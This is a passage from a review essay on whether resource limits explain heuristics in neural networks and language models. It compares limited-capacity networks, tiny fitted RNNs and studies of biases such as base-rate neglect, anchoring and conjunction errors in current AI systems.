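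In the loop task, the network went through the objects one by one, as brain activity suggested people did. It chose the next object on the loop 97 percent of the time. This was partly due to the design, because the researchers penalised the network early in training for considering objects off the route. They also stopped it from looking at a state in the tree before the state leading to it, which forced it to plan forward.

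The penalty for each computation step varied with the task, and the researchers adjusted the randomness of the network's choices to roughly match the data. The study therefore shows that a network penalized for computation can develop brain-like representations, but it doesn't estimate the equivalent penalty for people. It also provides little evidence about description length, because the penalty applies to running a procedure, not to storing one.

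*Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* trained recurrent networks on the same task with different combinations of limits, which the researchers had inferred from people's behaviour. Networks without limits found the optimal strategy and behaved unlike people. A limit on processing shifted them toward deciding in stages, and a limit on working memory affected how much they reconsidered earlier decisions. The network with all the limits matched people best, which suggests that no single limit was enough.

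### Networks fitted to choices

Researchers trained the networks described so far to do a task well, then compared them with people or animals. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead trained networks to predict the next choice of one particular person or animal. Their networks were small enough to understand, often with only one to four units.

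The researchers used eight datasets from six tasks in which monkeys, rats, mice or people learned from rewards. Tiny networks predicted choices better than standard models with the same number of changing internal variables. For the animals, the researchers compared the networks with more than 30 standard models. Networks with one to four units were enough for the animals, while networks with 5 to 20 units best described people's choices.

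A network with one unit remembers only one number, which corresponds to the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. Plotting this number against how much it changes after each outcome shows the whole strategy. One monkey chose between two options, and the better one switched without warning. The monkey's plot showed that unrewarded choices moved it toward indifference. Simple reinforcement learning, which adjusts an option's value after each payoff, does the same. A Bayesian learner that knows the task would instead treat a missing reward for one option as a reward for the other.

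The plots also revealed strategies that standard models had missed. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded option drifted toward the value of the other option instead of toward zero. When Li and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

This method reveals a strategy without explaining why it is good. The network learns to copy choices, so it would copy a bad habit as faithfully as a good one. Li and colleagues found that one pattern, a loss of preference after certain rewards, was stronger in animals that performed better (a correlation of 0.62), but this doesn't show why the pattern would help. BMI does explain why a strategy is good, but only for the environment and the limit that the modeller assumes. In Dasgupta's probability networks, having few units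 limits how well the network can do the task, whereas in Li and colleagues' networks the number of units estimates how many quantities one has to track to predict someone's choices.

The two methods could be combined. A tiny network fitted to the alien contests might show whether people's strategies change with feedback as BMI's do. The main obstacle is data. Tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal to beat standard models, and each participant in the alien contests made 300. Li and colleagues reduced the requirement to about 350 choices in one mouse task by training a large network on all the animals, then training a tiny one to copy its predictions for a single animal.

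### The same choices from a different mechanism

Li and colleagues also applied their plots to a network trained to earn rewards, and found that researchers had probably misread its strategy. In the two-stage task, each of two actions usually leads to its own state and occasionally to the other action's state. One state gives rewards more often than the other, and from time to time this reverses. If an action leads to its less common state and earns a reward, someone who understands the task should switch actions, because the other action leads to that state more often.

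Meta-trained networks show this pattern. Earlier researchers took it as evidence of model-based learning, in which the learner works out the value of each action from a model of where it leads. Binz and colleagues repeat this interpretation in their overview of meta-learned models. But a Bayesian learner that only tracks which state is currently better also switches after such a reward. In Li and colleagues' plots, the network closely resembled the Bayesian learner and not the model-based one.

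The network did not match the Bayesian learner exactly. When the Bayesian learner has a given preference, the same outcome always changes it by the same amount, but in the network the change also depended on earlier history. This would be expected of a network that keeps unnecessary distinctions, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected theirs did. Although the network performed well, its strategy also differed from that of animals doing the same task.

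### Is the heuristic in the weights?

Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of a network with a limited description length. Binz and colleagues identified the heuristics from their networks' outputs, which were estimated cue weights and choice probabilities. Binz and Endres characterised their exploration networks by fitting Gershman's formula to the choices, and they say they don't try to explain the algorithm or its implementation. The finding that a limited network "uses" the single-cue rule therefore means that its outputs resemble the rule's.

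These networks should be easier to analyse than most, because the penalty may leave few enough active connections to trace by hand. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) is also motivated mainly by the idea that simple weights are easier for people to understand, and it applies the minimum description length principle to networks for other tasks.

The analysis would differ by environment. When the cues are ranked, the network can learn the direction of the top cue by keeping a running total that goes up when the option with the higher value on that cue wins and down when it loses. A network that has found the single-cue rule would keep only this total, while an unlimited network would keep track of all four cues. When the directions are known, equal weighting doesn't require learning anything about individual cues, so the outcomes should barely change the relative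 weights inside the network.

A limited network might instead keep track of all four cues and discard three of them just before the output. Its choices would look the same, but it would still use all the connections needed to learn about those cues. Limited storage would then be a wrong, or at least incomplete, explanation of that network's heuristic.

Finding few active connections would not establish that the network uses only the top cue, because the penalty makes sparse connections almost certain. A better test is to cut the connections from the three less important cues and check whether the choices stay the same. Researchers could also replace the network's activations with those from a task in which a high value on the top cue is bad, and check whether its choices reverse. Mikulik and colleagues' translation test would also work, with a learner that uses only the top cue in place of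 the Bayesian one. An untrained network and MI, the version without a penalty, should serve as controls.

Such a result would also give a prediction about people. Binz and colleagues asked participants in the third alien experiment whether a high value on each attribute was good. Researchers could ask the same about the lower-ranked attributes in the first experiment, where most people relied on the top one. People who never learned about these attributes should answer at chance, while those who learned about them but left them out of their decisions should do better.

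## From human minds to AI systems: the argument and its premises

In the studies of people, the trained network is a stand-in for a learner that makes the best use of a given limit. The argument about AI systems runs the other way, because there the network itself is the thing to explain:

1. Small networks that train under a tight limit adopt heuristics, because these are the best strategies the limit allows.
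2. Language models and other AI systems are also networks that train under limits.
3. So when an AI system uses a heuristic, the heuristic is probably a good solution under its limits.

If a language model neglects base rates because it lacks capacity, a larger model should neglect them less, and training the error out of the same model should make it worse at something else. If the error is only a habit, training it out may not harm the model's other abilities.

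The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. The argument infers a limit from a heuristic, but BMI showed only that a limit can produce a heuristic. The inference also requires that a limit keeps the system from using a better strategy, that training rewards the task on which the heuristic appears, that training finds the best strategy available, and that the heuristic has no other likely source.

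### Which limit?

The penalty in BMI is severe by design, and developers of language models don't usually impose anything comparable. Their systems are limited by the number of weights, the number of layers between input and output, the training data, and the context window, the amount of text the system can take in at once.

The limits on AI systems differ from those on humans. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces many features of human thinking to limits on time, computation and communication, and argues that machines need not share those limits.

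| Limit | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn | Less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime | As much data as the budget allows; the training text of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take about 5,000 years to speak aloud |
| Computation | One brain of fixed capacity | More hardware when needed, though a finished network has a fixed size |
| Communication | No direct way to copy what one brain has learned into another | Direct copying of data and trained weights |

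Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube as an example. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, which never takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and their whole method fits in a booklet. A machine that can store the table doesn't need the human method. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people where they face the same constraints, for example when they have to adapt quickly to a new user.

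This counts against the simplest version of the argument. If a heuristic is a good solution under a particular limit, a system with different limits should have different heuristics. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) puts a human learner's language experience at 10 to 100 million words and a language model's at trillions, at least 10,000 times as much. If β represents a lack of experience, as in one reading of BMI, a language model's β should be close to zero.

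A fixed network size can still have the same effect as a penalty on each bit. A language model's weights have to serve a huge number of tasks, so space used by one procedure isn't available for others. In the invented example with three strategies, full weighting was 250 units longer than the single-cue rule and reduced the loss by 0.5 per task. Suppose each unit of length could instead reduce the total training loss by 20 somewhere else in the network. Full weighting then justifies its extra length only if it reduces the total loss by more than 250 × 20 = 5,000, so the task has to come up more than 10,000 times in training. If the task comes up between about 410 and 10,000 times, the single-cue rule is the best use of the space, and if it comes up less often than that, guessing is best.

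For this task, β is in effect 20 divided by the number of times the task comes up. A system without any explicit penalty could therefore use heuristics on rare tasks and weigh all the information on common ones. The calculation assumes that each task needs its own procedure, but networks can reuse the same connections for many tasks, which lowers the effective penalty.

The limit may also be on computation. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) and can do more only by writing out intermediate steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which language models chose between gambles. When the models first reasoned step by step, their choices almost always maximised expected value. Without this reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities completely.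 Ignoring the probabilities is a heuristic, but a shortage of storage can't explain it, because the weights were the same in both conditions.

More of one resource can also compensate for a tight limit on another. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained more than a thousand image-recognition networks with separate penalties on the width of the layers, the number of layers and the number of processing steps. Wide networks with few layers could be about as accurate as narrow ones with many. The claim that a heuristic is good "under a system's limits" is therefore too vague to test without specifying each limit and how tight it is.

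### What does training reward?

Researchers train the BMI networks on the same kind of task they use to observe the networks' heuristics, so a good solution to the training problem is also a good solution to the task. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) analyses language models with the same three ingredients, taken from the psychologist John Anderson: a goal, an environment and computational limits. The goal is to predict the next word, the environment is internet text, and the limits are those of the network's architecture. But people then use language models for other tasks, such as arithmetic or choosing between products.

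McCoy and colleagues compare this mismatch to the human taste for fatty food, which helped when such food was scarce and is harmful now. They predicted that a language model would be more accurate when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. When GPT-4, then the newest model they tested, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time if it was 29, a much less common number in text.

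Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. Suppose the network's imprecise count makes 29 three times as likely as 30, but 30 is four times as common as an answer. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 3 in favour of 30, so 30 is the best prediction given the imprecise count, even though it is wrong. With an exact count, the frequencies would make no difference. In cases like this, the argument can show at most that a heuristic is good for predicting text.

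The gap is wider when the training text contains human errors. Suppose 70 percent of its answers to the cab problem are "80 percent", which ignores the base rate. By Ortega and colleagues' argument, the network with the lowest loss gives this answer a probability of 0.7. An unlimited network would therefore reproduce the error more exactly than a limited one.

Language models also go through later stages of training, in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that training on human preferences may spread bias. Automatic checks, by contrast, reward correct answers directly. The conclusion that a heuristic is a good solution is therefore most plausible for systems trained with such checks, on the kinds of problems the checks covered.

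Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested which stage of training affects a model's biases more. They took two open language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each separately on its own instruction data, which teach a model to follow requests, and on the other's. Then they measured 32 biases. Models with the same original training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This suggests that many biases come from the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict text. However, the two models differ in training text, size and architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the models' limits. Itzhak and colleagues note that one could train the same model on different bodies of text, but consider this too expensive.

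Even with the right objective, the argument requires training to reach the best strategy that the limits allow. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees this. For small networks, researchers can check the result against an exact Bayesian solution, but for a language model nobody can compute the best possible network of the same size. Training may also end because the data or the money runs out, so a heuristic may be one that the network would have abandoned with more training. If every shortfall, including a small training budget, counted as a limit, no observation could refute the argument.

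### Did the network copy people?

The match between BMI and people was informative because the BMI networks trained on random numbers rather than human choices, so they could not have picked up the single-cue rule from people. Language models learn from text written by people who use heuristics, recommend them and write papers about them. When a language model makes the same error as people, that is therefore much weaker evidence that they share a limit.

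Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, copy human behaviour. They told the models about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models chose between a certain amount of one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the certain amount more often when it was in the currency people preferred. The effect shrank as the certain amount fell from 10 to 5, so the models copied people less when doing so meant giving up more money.

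In a second version, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would choose the 12 Tenits, so this choice isn't evidence of a preference for Tenits, but the models still leaned toward the currency that people had chosen. They also copied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, from research papers that describe it as a bias. The stronger the loss aversion in the paper, the stronger it was in the models' choices. The loss aversion result is less convincing because the models were instructed to answer using only the information provided.

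In all these experiments, the behaviour to copy was in the prompt. Language models followed reports of what people do even when the reports were irrelevant. This makes it more plausible that models copy heuristics from their training text, but the experiments don't show that any heuristic came from that text.

Copying can also produce errors larger than the human ones. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* reports that models often show human biases in exaggerated form. If 60 percent of people choose the safe option and a model always gives the most probable answer, it will choose the safe option every time.

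Some shared errors are hard to attribute to copying. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four language models for the probabilities of various events in 2025, such as rain or cold on a random day in England. The probability of A, plus the probability of B without A, minus the probability of A or B should always be zero. People's estimates typically give a result above zero, and the models' estimates did too. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler's explanation, in which a prior pulls every estimate toward 50 percent. With the five imagined cases from the earlier example, this pull would make the result 1/7, or about 0.14.

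On this account, a language model makes the error because it approximates Bayesian inference imperfectly, as people do. But the training text also contains people's estimates, which are already pulled toward 50 percent. A model that copied these estimates one by one would produce the same incoherent sums, even if the sums never appeared in the text.

### The case for the defence

The argument is stronger when it doesn't rely on AI systems resembling people. In some ways, AI systems suit this kind of explanation better than people do. Modellers have to guess what goal, environment and limits shaped the human mind, and they choose β by fitting it to people's choices. Developers know a language model's training objective because they wrote it, and they know its size and number of layers.

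Ku and colleagues' framework follows the neuroscientist David Marr in separating the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. For an AI system, the training objective defines the problem. When the system departs from the ideal solution, researchers can look for the procedure responsible. Ku and colleagues suggest using resource-rational analysis to work out, for example, how many tokens a language model should generate before it answers.

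They also describe errors that models are unlikely to have learned from text. Some models that take images as well as text sometimes combine features of different objects when describing several at once, for example reporting a red circle when the picture contains a red square and a blue circle. These errors become more frequent when the objects share more features, as expected if the same units process several objects in parallel. People make similar errors when they hold several objects in memory. A limit shared by people and models explains these errors better than imitation does, because few people write such mistakes down.

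The image networks of Butkus and colleagues are a similar case. They were trained without human reaction times, yet they spent longer on the images that took people longer to classify, and this held to some extent even after the researchers controlled for image difficulty. This supports the idea that a penalty on time can make a machine behave like a person. But the researchers imposed that penalty, and most AI systems train without one.

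Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that language models economise on computation even when nothing explicitly penalises its use. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen3 models a puzzle in which two of up to 16 variables determine an outcome. Given the logical rule and a series of trials, the models had to find the two variables. They could check the possible pairs one by one, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one ruled out, which requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables, and increasingly used elimination as the number of variables grew. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning itself.

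The models used elimination less when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" (XOR), which Hu and colleagues attribute to a single trial ruling out little under that rule. This explanation is doubtful. If 8 of 16 variables are on, one XOR trial leaves an average of about 60 of the 120 possible pairs, compared with about 77 when the rule is "both are on". The second rule does make the remaining pairs easier to track, because a positive outcome eliminates every variable that was off. Memory may therefore still explain the difference, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure how much of the models' resources either strategy uses or calculate which one would be best.

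If training didn't penalise computation, it can't have rewarded saving it either. The models may have switched strategies because long lists of pairs gave them more chances to make a mistake, or because their training text contained solutions that switch in the same way. At best, then, defenders can argue that networks of limited size adapt their strategies to the problem, sometimes in ways that people never showed them. It is still unclear whether a particular heuristic is such an adaptation.

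### Where the explanations disagree

There are three competing explanations for any heuristic in an AI system, and they make different predictions. The network may lack the capacity or the computation for anything better. It may have copied the heuristic from people. Or the tasks in its training data may have rewarded the heuristic, whether or not anyone in the text used it, much as training on Claude 2's tasks led ERMI to treat more of a feature as better.

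| Test | A limit causes the heuristic | The network copies people | The training tasks reward the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the network but keep the training text | It weakens | It stays, and matches people more closely | It stays where it suits the training tasks |
| Allow more reasoning before the answer | It weakens, if computation is the limit | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the text in which people use it | It stays | It disappears | It stays |
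| Change which cues matter in the training tasks | It changes to the best shortcut for the new tasks | It stays | It changes to suit the new tasks |
| Briefly train the same network on correct answers | It stays, or another ability suffers | It disappears at little cost | It disappears at little cost |
| Look for errors that people don't make | Some, where the machine's limits are tighter | None | Some, where an answer or task is rare in the text |

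Enlarging the network is the most useful test because it should make the network more coherent if a resource limit causes the incoherence, and less coherent if copying does. The larger models that Zhu and Griffiths tested were more coherent, which fits a limit, but the models also differed in their training data and computation, so a fair test should change only the size. Having a model reason for longer tests only a limit on computation, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) already reports that the persistent incoherence of seven recent models is unrelated to how long they reason.

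Heuristics appear throughout human writing, so researchers would find it difficult to remove the text that shows them from a large model's training data, but they could do it for a small model. They could write stories in which characters choose between products, and in half of the training sets have the characters decide by a single cue. If two networks of the same size were trained, one on each kind of set, and only the one trained on the single-cue stories used the single-cue rule, it would have learned the rule by copying.

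Briefly training a network on correct answers tests whether a better strategy fits into it. Ku and colleagues draw a related distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does in a given test. If rewording a question makes a heuristic disappear, the better procedure was already in the weights, so limited storage can't explain the heuristic.

The causes can also combine, which complicates every row of the table. In the counting example, the wrong answer requires both an imprecise count and a number that is unusually common in text. A larger network that counts exactly would not make this error, and neither would a network of the original size trained on text in which 29 and 30 are equally common. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests would find one cause and could easily mistake it for the only one.

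## Studies of trained AI systems: do limits explain their heuristics?

The most direct test of the argument is to change a system's limits, keep its training the same, and check whether its heuristics change. Most researchers can't afford to retrain a large language model at a different size, so the best-controlled experiments use small transformers. With finished commercial models, researchers can usually vary only how much a model writes before it answers.

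### Small transformers: memorising or generalising

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on controlled mixtures of tasks, much as Binz and colleagues trained their recurrent networks. In one of three set-ups, each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball. The network sees balls from one urn and predicts the next. The other two set-ups use regression and classification. The researchers varied the number of tasks in the mixture and the length of training.

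The researchers compared the networks with two Bayesian strategies. The memorising predictor uses the exact set of urns in the training mixture to work out which one it is facing. The generalising predictor uses only the method by which the researchers made the urns. In the earlier example, one coin lands heads 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After 6 heads in 10 flips, a memorising predictor assigns a high probability to the first coin, so it gives the next flip a 76 percent chance of heads. A generalising predictor that starts with every bias equally likely gives it 58 percent. The memorising predictor does better on these two coins but worse on a new one.

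Training minimises loss only on the training tasks, so a network without resource limits should end up memorising them. Networks trained on few tasks did memorise, while those trained on many behaved like the generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks started close to the generalising predictor and moved to the memorising one as training went on, which made them worse at new tasks.

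To predict which strategy a network will use, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as Bayesian inference about strategies. After N training steps, the odds of memorising (M) over generalising (G) are

log odds = γ N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^b − K_G^b)

L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and K is its complexity. The researchers estimated K by compressing the code and data that a predictor needs, so the memorising predictor becomes more complex with every urn it has to store. They fitted the numbers α, γ and b to the networks' predictions. (They write b as β, but it is an exponent, unlike the β that prices description length in BMI.)

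Like the BMI objective, the formula weighs loss against complexity. It also gives complexity less weight relative to loss as training goes on. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would halve that relative weight. This matches the second reading of β, in which a high β stands for little experience. It also explains why a network can start with the simple strategy and later give it up. The switch happens when the log odds are zero, and according to the formula, it comes disproportionately later as the number of tasks grows. The networks followed this prediction, except for the last two switches the researchers observed, which fell off the predicted curve.

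Across 72 combinations of layer width, sequence length and task size, the formula explained on average 97 percent of the variance in the networks' regression predictions. Its predictions for the urns had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks'. Some of this close fit is to be expected, because the two predictors already describe most of the networks' behaviour and the formula only has to place the boundary between them. But it also placed the boundary correctly for settings that the researchers had not used for fitting.

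Wurgaft and colleagues also varied a resource limit, the width of the layers that process each position in the sequence. Networks with wider layers memorised in more of the conditions and had a lower fitted b. For example, if the two predictors have complexities of 10,000 and 1,000, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.3 shrinks the difference between K_M^b and K_G^b from 68 to 8. The networks were trained without an explicit penalty on complexity, but they behaved as if there were one, and it was smaller for wider networks. This is the best evidence that the reasoning behind BMI can apply to networks trained in the ordinary way.

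The evidence has gaps. The experiments varied network width, but the penalty for complexity was estimated by fitting behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simple link between a predictor's compressed length and how hard it is for a transformer to implement, which they call a crucial limitation. They also fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks.

The simple strategy here may not be a heuristic. Both predictors use every observed ball, but the generalising one doesn't use the list of urns in the training mixture, which makes it better on new urns. A wider network that drops the strategy follows its training objective more closely but gets worse at what a user would probably want.

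*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found the same division with sequences in which each state depends only on the one before it, but varied the number of tasks instead of the size of the network. With few tasks, the network settled at the loss of the best memorising predictor. With many, its loss dropped abruptly to that of the best generalising predictor. On the way to memorising, the network passed through a stage close to a predictor that uses only how often each state occurs and ignores the order. This is a heuristic in the strict sense, but it disappeared when the same network was trained for longer, so the network's size can't have been the reason for it.

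Varying network size can also have the opposite effect from the one the argument predicts. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares two transformers that learned abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB, where the third item repeats the first or the second. The larger had 12 layers and 85.9 million weights, and the smaller had 2 layers and 0.53 million. The larger network first reached 95 percent accuracy by using the statistics of particular items. When its accuracy converged, the researchers' measure of the abstract rule was still at 0 percent, and it rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. In the smaller network, the measure was already at 96 percent when accuracy converged.

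The researchers attribute this to the small network having no room for the statistical solution, so that it had to learn the rule immediately. This agrees with Wurgaft and colleagues, since the tighter limit again led to the strategy with the shorter description. But here that strategy was the principled one, and the larger network used the shortcut. A limit favours whichever strategy has the shorter description for a given network, which may not be what a psychologist would call a heuristic.

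### Base rates and conjunctions

Older language models made the classic probability errors almost as soon as researchers tested them. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 committed the conjunction error, judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. According to *CogBias* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reported in 2024 that GPT-4 made this error and neglected base rates about as often as people.

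*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested six configurations, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one kind of base-rate problem, a test detects 90 percent of cases and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the rest. The base rate is 1, 10 or 30 percent, so the chance that a positive result is correct is 8, 50 or 79 percent. Someone who ignored the base rate and always answered 90 would be wrong by 44 percentage points on average.

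Jhang reports that performance on these problems had reached a ceiling in preliminary screening. In a later experiment, prompts that broke the update into short arithmetic steps brought errors close to the minimum, but asking a model to attach weights to several estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points. Requesting more output therefore helps if the extra output carries out the calculation, but not by itself.

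Conjunction errors have become rarer too. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8 percent of GPT-5's judgments violated the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5 percent of people's.

A looser limit could explain the improvement, since newer models are larger and reason for longer, but other explanations fit equally well. Developers now reward correct answers on problems that a program can check, and a program can check base-rate problems with stated numbers. The famous versions also appear in textbooks with their solutions. An older result that Jhang mentions is evidence against a limit. In 2024, Chadimová and colleagues replaced the suggestive words in a conjunction problem with meaningless strings, and models made fewer errors. The problem was as hard to compute as before, so the words' associations must have caused part of the error.

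Stating the numbers also makes the problems easier than most real-life judgments. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used a scenario about whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. When asked to reason, GPT-4o (2024) and a Claude model used the base rates quite accurately, although their answers deviated from the ideal. The same models judged a person who used base rates in an equivalent scenario to be incompetent and immoral. A model that can do the calculation may therefore still ignore the base rate where it has learned that people disapprove of using it, and more capacity would not change that.

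The opposite error, giving new evidence too little weight, seems to have lasted longer. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided over several rounds whether to convict a defendant. Both large and small models deviated from Bayesian updating, even when the prompt told them to follow it. They discounted weak evidence that contradicted stronger evidence from earlier rounds. Large models could imitate various non-Bayesian rules when asked, but small models could not do so consistently.

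### Gathering evidence

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) varied reasoning effort in a game with four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. A single red result raises a button's chance of being the biased one from 25 to 37.5 percent, and a single green result lowers it to about 6 percent. The best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be the biased one, which leads to the right answer in 67.8 percent of games.

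People succeeded in about 61 percent of games, and so did the best language models, such as GPT-5 mini. The researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player had collected. They attributed the gap between that rate and the player's own to poor inference, and the remaining loss to poor evidence. Across eight models, high reasoning effort cut the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points compared with low effort, but cut the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. Every model collected worse evidence than people did.

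Limited computation explains errors in the final decision much better than it explains poor sampling. At high effort, one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final decision, so it used more computation on sampling, where it improved less. The models may sample poorly out of habit, or because training rarely rewarded good sampling.

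Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of behaviour with a memory parameter, which describes whether a player forgets early evidence or holds on to it. The language models moved toward the human range when they reasoned more. Like a fitted β, the parameter describes behaviour and only indirectly measures a limit. The researchers also examined gpt-oss-20b's activations and found that they tracked the quantities the fitted model predicted.

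*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Gershman's two-machine games, which Binz and Schulz had used to test limited networks. It compared models such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 with ones that think before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These models, from 2024 and the first half of 2025, are several generations old. Thinking increased directed exploration, the tendency to try the less familiar machine, to about the human level.

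Binz and Schulz's networks also showed directed exploration only when resources were ample. This similarity gives some support to the view that a limit shapes how a system explores, but the two studies varied different limits. Binz and Schulz shortened the network's description, while Zhang and colleagues changed how much a model writes before choosing, in some cases without changing its weights.

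Even with thinking, the models adapted less well than people in a harder game with four machines and 300 choices. Each machine's average payoff drifts, so a poor machine can become the best one. Apart from random changes, a machine that starts 30 points below the long-run average closes half the gap in about 42 rounds. People kept checking the neglected machines, while the models did not direct their exploration effectively.

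These tests seem to leave out cue choice, the task on which BMI was built. Jagadish and colleagues trained small networks on tasks that Claude 2 had written, but did not have language models choose between options with ranked or directed cues. It is therefore an open question whether a current model uses the single-cue rule or equal weighting under the conditions in which people do, though testing this would take little effort.

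### Anchoring and longer reasoning

In an anchoring experiment, an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates. For example, a manager first asked whether to allocate more than 74 percent of a budget will then choose a larger share. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that Suri and colleagues found such shifts in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from before 2024. Later studies disagree about whether stronger models resist anchors better. Jhang cites a 2025 study in which larger models and reasoning models were more resistant, and another in which stronger GPT models remained susceptible even when told to ignore the anchor.

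*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tests the role of reasoning directly. Kraishan gave seven models, most of them from 2025, 30 short management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario has a neutral version and a manipulated version, and the model answers on a 7- or 11-point scale. The bias score is the shift in the model's answer between the two versions, as a share of the scale. For reasoning models, Kraishan set limits on thinking of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens each model used.

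| Ceiling on thinking tokens | Average used by Claude Haiku 4.5 | By GPT-5.1 | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The ceilings had much less effect than their labels suggest, so a study that relied on them would have compared nearly identical conditions. The clean comparison is between no thinking and some thinking in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Kraishan found no reliable decline in bias as any model thought more. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts without thinking, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .157).

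Anchoring was the only bias that clearly ran in the human direction. Framing effects, loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias tended in the opposite direction in all seven models, though only the reversal of framing was statistically reliable. Neither a shared limit nor straightforward copying predicts a reversal. The models may be overcorrecting because later training taught them to resist well-known biases, but Kraishan's experiment can't confirm this.

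Adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, which longer thinking had not done. With only five scenarios, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). If it holds up, these models had enough capacity to discount the anchor but didn't use it, which would be evidence against a resource limit as the cause of the anchoring.

Longer reasoning seems to help when a model can work out a problem's answer in steps. In Hu and colleagues' variable puzzle, DeepSeek-V3 fell to chance or below almost at once when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1 stayed nearly perfect when it could reason first. Task difficulty explained little of the models' choice of strategy. In the best statistical model, the number of possible pairs, the number of trials and their interaction accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in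 strategy, on a rough measure of fit. Hu and colleagues measured the length of the reasoning but assumed how many resources each strategy uses.

### Exchanging the training data

If a bias comes from human text, it should depend on the training data. Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data of OLMo-7B, a 2024 model, and the older T5-11B, and found that biases follow the original training more than the instruction data. They scored each tuned model on 32 biases and calculated the distances between the models' scores. Models with the same original training were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different original training were 1.33 apart. Grouping the models by instruction data instead gave averages of 1.24 and 1.28, hardly different from a random grouping.

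The difference is consistent but modest. It also doesn't mean that the biases were visible before tuning. Itzhak and colleagues report these scores for three biases, where 0 means no bias and positive scores run in the human direction:

| | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after | T5 before tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
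| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

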